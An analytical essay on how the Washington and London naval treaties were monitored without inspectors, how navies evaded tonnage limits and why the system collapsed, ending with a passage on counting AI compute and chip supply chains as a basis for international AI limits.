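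Salmond considered the naval treaty's main purpose financial and wrote that cutting fleets in proportion would not even discourage countries from going to war. But he also thought that ending the naval race removed the temptation to attack a growing rival "before it is too late". That is a political benefit from a limit on ships, which suggests that the two strategies overlap more than Goldman's division implies.

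A more serious objection is that the political settlement meant little because no country had to enforce it. Goldstein and Maurer conclude that Japan's actions in Manchuria in 1931 showed how weak the agreements on Asia were.

The objection holds for the promises on China. They would be tested only when some government wanted to break them, and the others would then have to decide whether to risk a war they had no duty to fight. The base freeze had also made such a war harder for them to win. But the objection does not apply to the alliance or to Shandong. Britain's obligation to Japan ended on a fixed date and Japanese troops left Shandong, and neither change depended on anyone's willingness to use force later.

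The Senate would almost certainly have rejected a treaty that required the United States to defend Pacific islands, let alone China. Even after the Senate had denied any commitment to use force, five more votes against would have defeated the Four-Power Treaty. The Anglo-Japanese alliance would then have remained in force, which was clearly worse for the United States than an agreement without enforcement. China, which had almost no navy and no ally, had much less reason to be satisfied with such an agreement.

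## How the powers counted each other's battleships without inspectors

The Five-Power Treaty created no inspection body and gave no government the right to enter another's dockyards. Each navy relied on what the others reported and published, and on what its own people could see, to judge whether they were keeping to the limits. This worked well for counting battleships, and no signatory secretly built one while the treaty was in force. It worked less well for judging how much ships weighed, and worse still for judging how well they could fight.

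### Names, weights and guns

The treaty listed ships by name, which made the count easy. The text in Harding and Hughes lists ten for Japan. Once Japan had scrapped the rest of its fleet, an observer who counted an eleventh battleship would have found a breach.

New ships had no names yet, so counting them depended on the treaty's definition of a capital ship. The definition set thresholds of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, so a government could not build a 15,000-ton "cruiser" with 10-inch guns and leave it out of its total. It also could not call such a ship an aircraft carrier, because a carrier had to be designed exclusively to carry aircraft. The treaty limited each capital ship to 35,000 tons and its guns to 16 inches.

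The treaty measured a ship's weight by standard displacement, which counted ammunition and provisions but not fuel. Leaving out fuel avoided penalizing navies that needed large oil tanks to cover long distances. It also made the figure hard to check, because outsiders would never see a ship sailing without fuel. Ships already in service kept their old national ratings, so the fleet totals of 1922 mixed different measures.

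Several other clauses dealt with ways around the count:

- Governments could not prepare merchant ships in peacetime to carry weapons, except by strengthening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches.
- They could not give or sell a warship to a foreign navy.
- Their shipyards could build warships for other countries, but only within the treaty's size limits, and they had to tell the other signatories when they signed the contract and laid the keel.
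- A signatory at war could not take over a warship that its yards were building for someone else.

In August 1914, Britain seized two battleships that its yards had built for the Ottoman Empire and renamed them *Agincourt* and *Erin*. The treaty later required Britain to scrap both.

### What each government had to report

When a government replaced a capital ship or carrier, it had to send the other four:

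1. the name of the ship it was replacing;
2. the date on which it authorised the new one;
3. the date on which it laid the keel;
4. the new ship's planned standard displacement, its length and beam at the waterline, and its average draught, which is how deep it sits in the water;
5. the date of completion, with the same measurements for the finished ship.

The treaty also set a timetable for how many keels each navy could lay each year and which old ships it would scrap when the new ones were finished. The United States could start two battleships in 1931 and complete them in 1934, when it would scrap the *Florida*, the *Utah* and the *Wyoming*. Japan could start one ship a year from 1931 to 1939. By 1942 the American, British and Japanese navies would have replaced every battleship they had kept in 1922. A keel laid in the wrong year would have been suspicious even if the government had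 an explanation.

Nobody followed this timetable. In the London treaty of 1930, printed in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the five powers agreed not to lay the keels due between 1931 and 1936, although France and Italy could still build the ships they had been entitled to start in 1927 and 1929. This made Britain, the United States and Japan even easier to monitor, since any battleship keel they laid in those years would have broken the agreement unless it replaced a ship lost by accident.

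### Watching the shipyards

A government that meant to cheat could have built a ship without reporting it, but the other navies were confident that they would find it themselves. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, quote an Admiralty official writing in 1921 that "it would not be long before the Admiralty heard" of a new battleship or submarine. A French speaker at the Washington conference doubted that anyone could lay a keel and prepare the dockyards "without the world knowing it". A battleship was about 600 or 700 feet long, and shipyards usually built one in the open, on a riverbank or harbour front, with thousands of workers.

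Navies also gathered information through naval attachés, officers posted to embassies who met foreign officers, read the local press, visited ports where the hosts allowed it and collected reports from people who had been there. *Italian heavy cruiser Gorizia under repair in November 1941* (2024) gives an example from after the treaty years. The American attaché in Rome passed on an eyewitness's account that the cruiser was at La Spezia on 20 November, under repair but with no sign of activity on board. A witness on the quay could see where a ship was and whether anyone was working on it, but could not tell how much it weighed.

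Budgets were another source, because Congress and the British Parliament voted money for warships in public, usually years before the ships were ready. Japan's parliament also had to approve naval spending. The scrapping was just as easy to follow. When the five governments exchanged ratifications in August 1923, the US Navy Department already knew that Britain had made eighteen of its old ships unfit for war and sold seventeen of them.

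Battleships also took about three years to build, which gave rivals a long time to notice. Suppose one navy secretly starts a ship, and its rival finds out after six months and needs another six months to obtain the money for its own. If both ships take three years to build, the cheater is ahead for one year, from the end of year three to the end of year four. The long building time does not shorten that lead, but it gives the rival two and a half years of warning before the cheater's ship can fight. During that time, the rival can protest, stop scrapping its old ships or start several new ones.

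### Existence, size and fighting quality

A power could know that a rival was building a battleship without knowing how large it was or how well it would fight. In October 1934, the day before Italy laid the keels of the *Littorio* and the *Vittorio Veneto*, the naval correspondent of The Times reported both ships by name in a dispatch printed in Papers Past's *Sea Terror*. The correspondent wrote that they would displace 35,000 tons and carry 16-inch guns, and concluded that no British battleship could catch them or fight them on equal terms. The names and the date were right, but the finished ships had 15-inch guns and displaced over 40,000 tons.

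According to Coe and Vaynman, the Admiralty advised the cabinet in 1932 that inspection was unnecessary to verify the number of ships or the size of their guns, since "there can be no real doubt as to the facts in such matters". It accepted that spies would miss a small excess in tonnage, but expected them to notice a large one.

Extra weight was hard to see, as a rough calculation shows. The American navy's 1922 plan for turning the unfinished battlecruiser *Lexington* into a carrier, reproduced by the Naval Historical Center, gives a waterline length of 850 feet and a beam of 104 feet 10 inches. If the hull filled about 70 per cent of a rectangle that size, it covered some 62,400 square feet of water. A ton of seawater takes up 35 cubic feet, so each extra 1,800 tons or so would make the ship sit one foot deeper. An extra 3,000 tons would lower it by only about 20 inches, and its fuel,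 which did not count toward the treaty limit, could lower it by more than that.

Several navies took advantage of this uncertainty or of loose wording. The table compares official tonnages with the standard displacements that naval histories now give.

| Ships | Official tons | Approximate actual tons | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Myōkō* class cruisers (Japan) | 10,000 | 11,000 | 10% |
| *Gorizia*, cruiser (Italy) | 10,000 | 11,700 | 17% |
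| *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, carriers (United States) | 33,000 | 36,000 | 9% |
| *Littorio* and *Vittorio Veneto*, battleships (Italy) | 35,000 | 40,600 | 16% |

Some excess weight was accidental, because designers could underestimate how heavy a ship would be and admirals asked for more equipment after construction had begun. But Britain's *Nelson* and *Rodney* came out at about 34,000 tons, below the limit.

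The *Lexington* and the *Saratoga* were overweight because of how the Americans interpreted the treaty. It allowed a navy to add up to 3,000 tons to a ship it was keeping, to protect it against aircraft and submarines. The American navy claimed this allowance for two ships it was still building, and kept listing them at 33,000 tons, with a note that the figure left out the extra protection. This reading was doubtful because the clause covered re-equipping "existing tonnage", but the Americans did not hide it.

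Italy concealed the weight of the *Gorizia*, and Britain learned of it by accident. In August 1936 the ship's aviation fuel tank exploded, and it put into Gibraltar, a British base, for temporary repairs, according to Destinations Journey's *Italian Heavy Cruiser Gorizia*. The online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG) reports that British officials examined the ship there and concluded that it was over 10,000 tons, but made no formal complaint. Britain already had serious quarrels with Italy over Ethiopia and Spain that summer, and may not have wanted another about a cruiser's weight. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article about checking limits on AI, draws a similar lesson from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Instruments can reduce doubt about compliance, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

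The Admiralty was probably right that a few overweight ships would not decide a war, but cheating on every ship was a greater risk. If Japan had built its full 315,000 tons of battleships and exceeded the limit on each by 16 per cent, as Italy did, it would have gained about 50,000 tons. That is almost the difference between the 60 per cent it accepted and the 70 per cent its admirals wanted.

The *Yamato* shows how much a determined government could hide. Japan laid its keel at Kure in November 1937, ten months after the limits lapsed, so keeping the ship secret broke no treaty. The navy screened the work from view and officially described the 18.1-inch guns as 16-inch. Foreign governments still knew that Japan was building something large. Early in 1938 Britain, the United States and France asked whether Japan was building ships over 35,000 tons, and Tokyo refused to answer. The *Yamato*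 displaced over 60,000 tons, but American wartime estimates put it at about 45,000. Japan's secrecy shows that the Admiralty had been too confident about guns.

Fighting quality was even harder to judge. The treaty did not limit speed, armour thickness or the accuracy of a ship's guns, or require governments to report them. Markle (1985), in *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*, describes how American codebreakers learned that the *Nagato* could reach 26 knots after its modernisation in the 1930s. They inferred that the *Mutsu* and the new *Yamato* class would be about as fast, which influenced the American decision to design the *North Carolina* and a new *Washington* for 27 knots. An attaché might never have learned the *Nagato*'s speed, because warships rarely show their top speed in front of foreigners.

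Even a visible improvement could cause a dispute. The Americans altered the guns of their *Nevada* class battleships to point higher and shoot farther. The British argued that this broke the treaty, which prohibited changes to the "general type of mounting" of a ship's main guns. Both governments knew what the Americans had done, so an inspector could not have settled the argument.

### Why inspection can prevent an agreement

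Governments could have reduced the doubt about tonnage by letting foreign officers into their shipyards. Coe and Vaynman argue that governments seldom allow this because an inspector who can prove that a country is keeping its promise can usually also see where it is weak, and a rival might use that knowledge in a war. Arms control is rare, they argue, because this risk is often too great.

They set this out in a mathematical model. One country could arm secretly and the other watches it. If the future counts almost as much as the present, the first country keeps its promise when

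[*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *pG* − *k*

Here *p* is the chance that cheating produces a usable weapon within a given period, and *d* is the chance that the other side spots the attempt. *S* is the value of the agreement, which the cheater loses if caught. *G* is what the cheater would gain from the weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from discovery, assuming a finished weapon cannot stay secret, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

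Suppose that *p* is 0.1, *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1. The temptation is then 4. If the rival would spot only one attempt in five, the expected loss is 2.8, so cheating is worthwhile. The loss rises to 9.1 if the rival would spot nine in ten, which is enough to deter cheating. With these numbers, the agreement holds as long as the rival would catch at least one attempt in three, so monitoring can be good enough even if it would miss most attempts.

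Battleships took years to build, and the shipyards were in plain view, so no country could add many quickly or secretly. Spies, attachés and newspapers were enough to keep count, and nobody had to admit inspectors. Armies and air forces could grow faster, because a country with conscription could call up trained men quickly and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. The Allies had inspectors in Germany after the war, and both Britain and France thought the system worked, but Britain did not want inspectors at home. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover how far Britain's stocks of war material had run down. If France saw the "bareness of the cupboard", as the navy minister put it, the French might stop believing Britain's promise to defend them against Germany. The Americans expected to lose more by revealing secrets than they would gain from inspection,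 and worried about what Japan would learn of their defences in the Philippines.

Navies put up with doubtful tonnage figures partly because checking them properly would have revealed details useful to an enemy. To verify a ship's weight, an inspector would have needed the builder's records of what went into it, and those records would also have shown how much of the weight was armour and how much was machinery.

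Coe and Vaynman's theory is less successful at explaining which ships the powers chose to limit. It predicts an agreement whenever a country can observe its rival well enough on its own. Cruisers were nearly as easy to watch as battleships, and the Admiralty expected to hear of new submarines too, yet the 1922 treaty did not limit the number of either. Being able to count a weapon made a limit possible, but governments still had to agree on how many each should have. Coe and Vaynman also maintain that the naval treaties had no provision for cooperative monitoring, but the Washington treaty required reports, and they count voluntary reporting as a form of cooperation. The reports revealed little that was secret, so the omission does not damage their main argument.

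Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* asks why some agreements have intrusive inspections and others rely on self-reporting. It argues that governments that expect each other to cheat will sign only if political change makes them less sure of this, and that even then they will insist on a high level of monitoring. The Washington powers do not fit this argument easily, because they had been in an arms race until 1921 and yet settled for self-reporting. Perhaps they needed nothing stronger because they could already see each other's battleships well.

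### Telling a battleship from a merchant ship

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 kinds of weapon on two features of the technology. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets an inspector might see.

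| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell from civilian technology | Best prospects: long-range missiles from about 1970 | Modest prospects, with little or no inspection: warships, aircraft |
| Hard to tell from civilian technology | Modest prospects, with close inspection: nuclear materials | Worst prospects: cyber weapons, drones |

A battleship was easy to recognise by its heavy guns and thick armour, and it was built differently from a merchant ship. Converting a liner into something similar would have taken a long time and produced a poor warship. But Vaynman and Volpe put naval vessels among the technologies with many uses, so the battleship meets only one of their two conditions for an easy agreement. They think this is why the treaties of 1922 and 1930 relied on each country's own intelligence. The powers could do without inspectors because warships were distinctive,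 and they had good reason to keep inspectors out because ships were so important to their navies and trade.

This classification makes more sense for the shipyard than for the battleship, which had no civilian use. The New York Shipbuilding Corporation, which built the *Washington*, also built merchant ships, so an inspector sent to measure a battleship there could have looked at whatever was on the next slipway. Someone watching from across the river could still have counted the battleships, but would have seen much less of the yard's other work.

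## Competition outside the limits and the end of the treaty system

According to Costlow, Hughes told the Washington conference that its naval treaty "ends, absolutely ends" the race in naval armaments. He was very nearly right about battleships among the three leading powers until 1937. But the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, and the three powers were soon competing in cruisers.

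### The cruiser race

Cruisers were fast, lightly armoured ships that scouted for the battle fleet and protected or attacked merchant shipping. The treaty limited them to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, well above most existing cruisers, which had guns of 6 inches or less. A navy that kept building small cruisers risked sending them against foreign ships with far heavier guns, so within a few years each navy was designing its new cruisers up to the limit. Japan and Italy secretly exceeded it.

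By 1927 Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction, against 155,000 for the United States, according to a 1991 article by Jon Hoffman, a Marine Corps officer who taught history at the US Naval Academy. Japan also had 72 destroyers built since the war, many more than the United States. By early 1930 Britain and its dominions had built or started fifteen heavy cruisers (those with 8-inch guns), and Japan twelve. The United States wanted more than either but had finished only two.

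Bruce Berkowitz compares the 1922 treaty to price controls, which hold prices down without removing the causes of inflation. The comparison partly fits the cruiser race, but that race was much smaller than the one it replaced. In 1930 the three powers allowed themselves 435,200 tons of heavy cruisers, about 40 per cent of the 1,079,100 tons of new capital ships on Hughes's lists. Maurer, in Goldstein and Maurer, considers the cruiser competition much cheaper and less provocative than the battleship race would have been.

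The treaty also shifted spending towards aircraft carriers, though few admirals had wanted that. Hoffman reports that the US Navy's General Board put battleship modernisation first and carriers last in its budget requests after 1922. The navy had the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga* only because the treaty had left it with two battlecruiser hulls it could not otherwise use.

Japan's planners used ship types the treaty did not limit to make up for the battleships they had lost under it. Suetsugu Nobumasa, the officer who had drafted Katō Kanji's protests from Washington, worked out an "attrition strategy" in which large, fast submarines would attack the American fleet as it crossed the Pacific. The navy later gave heavy cruisers the same task. Under the navy's rule that an attacker needed a 50 per cent margin, a Japanese fleet of 315,000 tons was safe against 472,500 tons. The submarines and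 cruisers therefore had to sink or turn back only 52,500 tons of American battleships before the main battle, a tenth of the 525,000 tons the treaty allowed.

But American cruisers frightened the Japanese navy too. A staff study of late 1929, which Sadao Asada quotes in Goldstein and Maurer, warned that the cruisers' long range could link Hawaii, Guam, the Philippines, Samoa and the Aleutians, so that the Pacific was "seemingly reduced to an American lake". If this was right, the cruisers were weakening the protection Japan had gained from the ban on new bases. The study's writers were arguing for more Japanese cruisers, so they had a strong reason to exaggerate.

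### Japan's defence policy of 1923

Katō Tomosaburō became prime minister in June 1922 and stayed on as navy minister for most of the following year. He wanted to let civilians serve as navy minister and to put the Naval General Staff, which drew up the war plans, firmly under the minister, but he was too ill to do either. Meanwhile, Katō Kanji became the staff's vice-chief and soon dominated it.

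Japan's army and navy staffs agreed on a new Imperial National Defence Policy before consulting the prime minister, who reluctantly consented. The government adopted it in February 1923. The policy made the United States the main hypothetical enemy of both services, although the army had previously put Russia first. It accused the Americans of an economic invasion of China and of discriminating against Japanese immigrants, and concluded that "sooner or later a clash with our Empire will become inevitable".

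Asada calls this an irony of history, because the naval treaty had just made it infeasible for either navy to attack across the Pacific. The limits on means had worked, but the staff's beliefs about American motives had not changed. The treaty was unlikely to change them, since the grievances in the policy were about trade and race, which scrapping battleships did not address. Katō Kanji had watched the United States agree to give up almost all of its 1916 programme and still came home talking of "Anglo-American oppression".

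The cuts also created opponents of the treaty. The entering class of 1922 at Japan's Naval Academy was less than a fifth the size of the previous one, and many serving officers lost their posts. Those who remained trained harder to make up for the treaty ratio. Katō Kanji, who took command of the Combined Fleet in December 1926, ordered relentless night exercises. Four cruisers collided during one of these exercises in August 1927, causing 120 casualties. Afterwards, Katō told his commanders to devote themselves even more to such drills.

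He and his subordinates saw Admiral Coontz's 1925 voyage to Australia and New Zealand as a full rehearsal of an attack on Japan. They had some reason to, since American planners were looking for ways to cross the Pacific without new bases.

### Geneva, 1927

President Calvin Coolidge invited the naval powers to Geneva to limit the smaller ships as well. France and Italy declined. The British, American and Japanese delegations met from 20 June to 4 August 1927 and failed to agree, mainly because of a quarrel between Britain and the United States.

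The Americans proposed to extend the 5:5:3 ratio to cruisers, with 300,000 tons each for themselves and Britain and 180,000 for Japan. They wanted 25 of their cruisers to be of the largest type. Britain wanted 70 cruisers, 560,000 tons in all, to protect its trade routes, and it wanted future designs to be smaller and cheaper. At Britain's preferred average of 8,000 tons, the American ceiling would have allowed it only 37 cruisers.

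Equal tonnage had worked for battleships because their main purpose was to fight other battleships. Cruisers did several jobs, and the number a navy needed depended on the length of its sea routes and how many bases it had. The Americans had few bases and wanted ships with long range, while Britain had many bases and a large merchant fleet to protect, so it wanted many cruisers. Neither government expected to fight the other, but the US Navy would not accept a smaller cruiser force than Britain's, and the Admiralty would not accept equality at a level it thought too low.

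Japan's quarrel with the United States drew less attention but was no closer to settlement. Rear-Admiral Hilary Jones, the senior American naval adviser, told the Japanese privately that if they refused 60 per cent, the United States would impose it through a naval race "backed by its unlimited wealth". The Japanese and British delegates then worked out a compromise that would give Japan 65 per cent in cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines. The Japanese delegates put this at 68.7 per cent overall, just short of the 70 Tokyo had instructed them to get. Ōsumi Mineo, the vice-minister of the navy and an ally of Katō Kanji, ordered the delegates to withdraw the offer, and the Americans disliked it too. Asada thinks an open clash over the ratio was very close when the conference collapsed.

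### London, 1930

Britain and the United States settled their dispute before and during the London conference of 1930, with much personal effort by President Herbert Hoover and Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald. The two countries divided cruisers into a heavy class, with guns above 6.1 inches, and a light class, and set separate limits for each. The United States could have more heavy cruisers and Britain more light ones. Britain accepted 339,000 tons of cruisers, 40 per cent less than it had asked for at Geneva.

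The limits, from the treaty text in NavWeaps, were to apply at the end of 1936:

| | United States (tons) | Britain (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan / US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.8% |

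The three powers also extended the naval holiday to the end of 1936 and gave up nine more capital ships: five British, three American and one Japanese. That left fleets of 15, 15 and 9, so the number of ships finally matched the 5:5:3 ratio. France and Italy did not join the limits on smaller ships. If a country outside those limits built enough to endanger one of the three powers, the threatened power could exceed its own limits after explaining why, and the other two could then build in proportion.

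Japan had come to London with three demands: 70 per cent of the American total, 70 per cent in heavy cruisers, and 78,000 tons of submarines. It got the first almost exactly. On heavy cruisers, Senator David Reed and the Japanese ambassador, Matsudaira Tsuneo, compromised on timing. The United States could have 18 ships but would finish only 15 by 1935, and the last three no earlier than 1936, 1937 and 1938. Japan's twelve would therefore equal 72 per cent of the American tonnage in 1935 and fall to 60 per cent only after the treaty had expired. The compromise was clever, but it also gave the Japanese navy a good reason to refuse renewal.

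The third demand failed. Katō Kanji, by then chief of the Naval General Staff, complained that with 52,700 tons of submarines Japan would have trouble capturing the Philippines and patrolling as far as Hawaii. Those tasks were hard to reconcile with his longstanding claim that the navy's requirements were defensive.

### The revolt in Japan's navy

By now the navy had split into two camps. The treaty faction, strongest in the navy ministry, followed Katō Tomosaburō's view that Japan could not win a shipbuilding race and should avoid one. The fleet faction, strongest in the General Staff and among officers at sea, followed Katō Kanji. The split partly reflected the leaders' careers, since the ministry's leading men had spent years dealing with budgets and politicians, while most of the staff's leaders had spent theirs in the fleet.

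Wakatsuki Reijirō, a former prime minister who led the delegation in London, wanted to accept the compromise. His naval advisers did not, and the two sides sent conflicting telegrams to Tokyo, some in secret. When a finance ministry official brought up the cost of warships, Rear-Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, threatened to hit him. Katō Kanji asked a colleague in London for "more and more telegrams about Anglo-American oppression" that he could use to stir up the public.

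Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi overruled the General Staff. He told the navy's vice-minister that he would not let the conference fail, "though I lose my life itself". The government accepted the treaty on 1 April 1930. Its opponents argued that the emperor alone commanded the armed forces and that a cabinet could not decide their strength against the staff's advice. In November an ultranationalist shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo station, and he died of the wound the next summer.

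Katō Tomosaburō had been an admiral with enough authority to silence opposition in the navy, but Hamaguchi was a civilian, and his navy minister, Takarabe Takeshi, wavered throughout. The treaty's supporters won the vote but lost the navy's support. In July 1930 the Supreme Military Council advised the emperor that the navy opposed keeping the London limits after 1936. As navy minister from 1933, Ōsumi forced out or retired the treaty faction's leading officers. Naval officers also took part in a wave of political murders in 1932, and three of those involved in the 15 May plot came from the academy classes affected by the 1922 cuts.

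The Japanese army had seized Manchuria in September 1931. David Armstrong, in Goldstein and Maurer, traces this partly to changes in China, where Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists for the first time looked as if they might recover the region. The collapse of world trade had also discredited the Japanese politicians who promised prosperity through cooperation. Neither cause had much to do with battleships. The invasion violated the Nine-Power Treaty on China, also signed at Washington, but Japan could still comply with the naval limits.

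### Two years' notice

No government could leave the Five-Power Treaty before the end of 1936, and leaving required two years' notice. Once one power left, the treaty ended for all, so no power would stay bound while a rival built. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for leaving at the end of 1936. The Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934) had reported "great rejoicings" at the decision, which Tokyo's naval authorities announced by wireless to every squadron and base.

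In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* (1934), Saito said that his government wanted to end the ratio system and to abolish or strictly limit "aggressive war vessels", and that it had no intention of "naval aggrandisement". According to Hoffman, the Japanese navy began designing the giant battleships of the *Yamato* class that same year.

The American reply was mild. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State*, Secretary of State Hull (1934) expressed regret, noted that the limits had two years left to run, and offered to negotiate. In a telegram from those weeks, the State Department observed that Japan had a legal right to leave but had acted illegally in breaking the Nine-Power Treaty. The Times, quoted in Papers Past's *Naval Treaty*, called the event "none the less grave because it was universally foreseen".

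Britain and the United States spent much of the two years trying to save part of the system. A second London conference opened in December 1935. Japan demanded equality, did not get it, and walked out on 15 January 1936. In March, Britain, the United States and France signed a treaty that capped the size and guns of individual ships but not their number. They also promised in the preamble to exchange information on naval construction (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). The signatories could exceed the limits if countries outside the treaty did, and in 1938 they raised the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 tons to 45,000.

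They also designed new ships. Britain laid the keels of two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it legally could. The United States and Japan followed that autumn. The first British ship was ready in late 1940, the first American one in the spring of 1941, and Japan's first, the *Yamato*, nine days after Pearl Harbor. The exit clause prevented a breakout in battleships because all three countries had the same warning and started building in the same year, so Japan got no new battleship into service before its rivals could respond.

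The Americans made less use of the warning in the rest of their fleet. Krepon notes in Arms Control Wonk that their 1936 plans aimed to reach even the strength the treaties allowed only in 1942. President Franklin Roosevelt had taken money for ships from economic recovery funds in 1933, and serious rebuilding began in 1934. But *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) describes Roosevelt as still hoping, after the Japanese walked out, that American restraint would bring them back to negotiations.

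### How far the rivals felt safer

Britain and the United States came to fear each other less. After 1922 they argued over cruisers, sometimes bitterly, but the argument never grew into the contest that Lloyd George had feared. Maurer credits the conference with heading off an "incipient cold war" between them. It must have helped that they had few other serious quarrels.

The evidence from Japan is mixed. In 1928 a navy committee under Vice-Admiral Nomura Kichisaburō found the Washington treaty "on the whole advantageous" and reported that relations with America had improved so much that no remaining problem was serious enough to cause a war. It also wrote that it was to Japan's advantage to keep the English-speaking powers "tied down" to the ratio. Costlow attributes almost the same words to Katō Tomosaburō, so they may be the committee's summary of his thinking. A dissenting opinion attached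 to the report predicted war over the Chinese market.

Both groups of officers had watched the same six years of American behaviour. Congress had let the navy fall below its treaty limits, and the committee's majority thought American policy was increasingly friendly. Katō Kanji believed that the United States held back in China only because Japan was armed and the United States lacked offensive power. American restraint could not reassure someone who believed this, because he would take each year of peace as proof that the deterrent was working. The majority thought better of American intentions than Katō Kanji did, but it was no more willing to depend on them and still insisted on 70 per cent in auxiliary ships.

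### What the treaty saved

By Hoffman's account, American naval spending fell to about a sixth of its 1918 level and stayed near there until 1934. Much of that fall would have come with peace anyway, since 1918 was a war year. Japan's naval budget is a better test because it peaked after the war, in 1921, and then dropped by roughly half by the middle of the decade. Prime Minister Takahashi Korekiyo told parliament that thanks to the conference Japan could cut military spending and "have a little surplus for the future".

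The US naval budget would probably have fallen without a treaty. Hoffman points out that before the conference Congress had already rejected Wilson's second programme, slowed the first, and cut the navy's personnel below what the existing fleet needed. He concludes that the Western navies would have been no bigger without the treaties.

That is harder to believe of Britain. In February 1921 Winston Churchill, alarmed by the American and Japanese programmes, wanted about four new capital ships a year for four or five years. But as chancellor of the exchequer from 1924 to 1929, he pressed for lower naval spending. His new job explains some of the change, but so does the disappearance of the ships that had worried him, since each government's savings depended on what the others built.

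Cruiser building makes it doubtful that tight budgets alone would have ended the battleship race. Cruisers had no limit on numbers until 1930, and although the same finance ministers paid for them, tight budgets only slowed construction. Japan and Britain went ahead, and the United States joined in later. The comparison is rough, because battleships cost far more, so parliaments would have resisted them harder, and some of the cruiser money was available only because the treaty had stopped battleship building.

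Estimates of the fleets that would have existed without the treaty differ widely. Thomas Buckley, in Goldstein and Maurer, calculates that if all three powers had completed their programmes, the American, British and Japanese fleets would have been in a ratio of 10 to 11 to 9 in 1928. Hoffman thinks Japan would have had 55 per cent of the American tonnage, close to the figure for the ships on Hughes's lists. On Buckley's assumptions, Japan lost a third of its relative strength under the treaty, while on Hoffman's it gained slightly. The main uncertainty is whether Japan could have paid for the whole eight-eight fleet, which Katō Tomosaburō doubted.

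### Did the limits only reflect the politics of the day?

Costlow argues that arms control typically ratifies decisions governments have already made and does not improve relations between hostile powers. The end of the treaty system supports this. The limits lasted while all three governments wanted them, and collapsed when Japan's government no longer did.

The beginning of the treaty system fits less well. All three governments wanted relief from the cost, but Maurer shows that most of those involved expected an agreement that would let them keep building. The US Navy wanted to finish the whole 1916 programme, the British expected to build at least some new ships, and the Japanese navy had considered fleets of eight battleships with four or six battlecruisers. Maurer compares the likely result to the American and Soviet missile agreements of the 1970s, which allowed many new weapons. Some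 treaty was likely given the politics of 1921, but Hughes's proposal made its limits much stricter.

Maurer shares part of Costlow's conclusion, writing that arms control "cannot exist in a political vacuum". Goldman similarly argues that governments must deal with political conflicts alongside weapons. But a limit that depends on political support can still change what governments build while that support lasts.

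### Did restraint weaken deterrence?

The most serious charge against the treaties is that they left Britain and the United States too weak to deter Japan. Costlow argues that Congress put off building ships because it expected the next conference to limit them, and that British politicians were equally reluctant to build. Maurer calls it "a serious strategic blunder" to have kept trying to preserve the system in the 1930s, when its breakdown should have been the signal to rearm. The historian Corelli Barnett went further and called the conference one of the major catastrophes of English history. He thought Britain should have kept its alliance with Japan and built more ships.

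Costlow argues both that the treaty merely ratified cuts that would have happened anyway and that it caused disarmament. These criticisms are compatible only if the treaty did little in 1922 and did its damage later, by influencing budgets. Likewise, if the treaty's defenders credit it with a decade of savings, they cannot blame the weak fleets entirely on Congress.

The treaty limits seldom held back American shipbuilding. Hoffman notes that Hoover did not request a single new ship as president, that Congress voted no construction money in 1932 or 1933, and that the government spent almost nothing on fortifying Hawaii, although the treaty allowed it. In 1936 the navy was still more than 50,000 tons below its carrier limit. Since Congress did not pay for all the ships the treaties allowed, it probably would not have paid for more without them. Japan built up to its carrier limit, but its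 construction of smaller ships fell to a post-war low in 1930 and 1931, when its government was enforcing the London treaty. Without limits in those years, the gap between the two navies might have been worse for the Americans.

The charge is stronger in Britain's case. Admiral David Beatty, the head of the navy, warned in 1921 that ten years without orders would leave British yards less able to build large warships when the holiday ended. The treaty did stop those orders, and Britain could not quickly replace the lost skilled workers and plant by spending more.

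By September 1941 American naval construction had become the threat to Japan. A Japanese government paper of that month, quoted by Costlow, warned that the US Navy would overtake Japan's "after next autumn" and that Japan would then have to give in without a fight. Maurer and Maurer describe the attack on Pearl Harbor as a jump through this "window of opportunity". The limits had lapsed almost five years earlier. The window was so narrow because of the enormous fleet that Roosevelt had ordered since the late 1930s, and Japan chose to strike before the ships were finished.

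## What can be counted in AI compute, and why the count reassures less

The battleship limits lasted partly because each navy could count the others' ships for itself. Researchers who want governments to limit AI have looked for something similar to count, and many have chosen compute. A developer trains a model by having computers adjust the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until it performs well. This takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, usually on thousands of specialised chips. A compute cap could limit the operations used to train one model, or the chips one party may hold.

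### The case for counting chips

Very few companies can make AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes several bottlenecks in the supply chain. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Only ASML builds the lithography machines needed to make those processors. Two or three companies dominate the production of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. China has its own emerging supply chain, but it would be very hard to build a secret copy of the whole chain.

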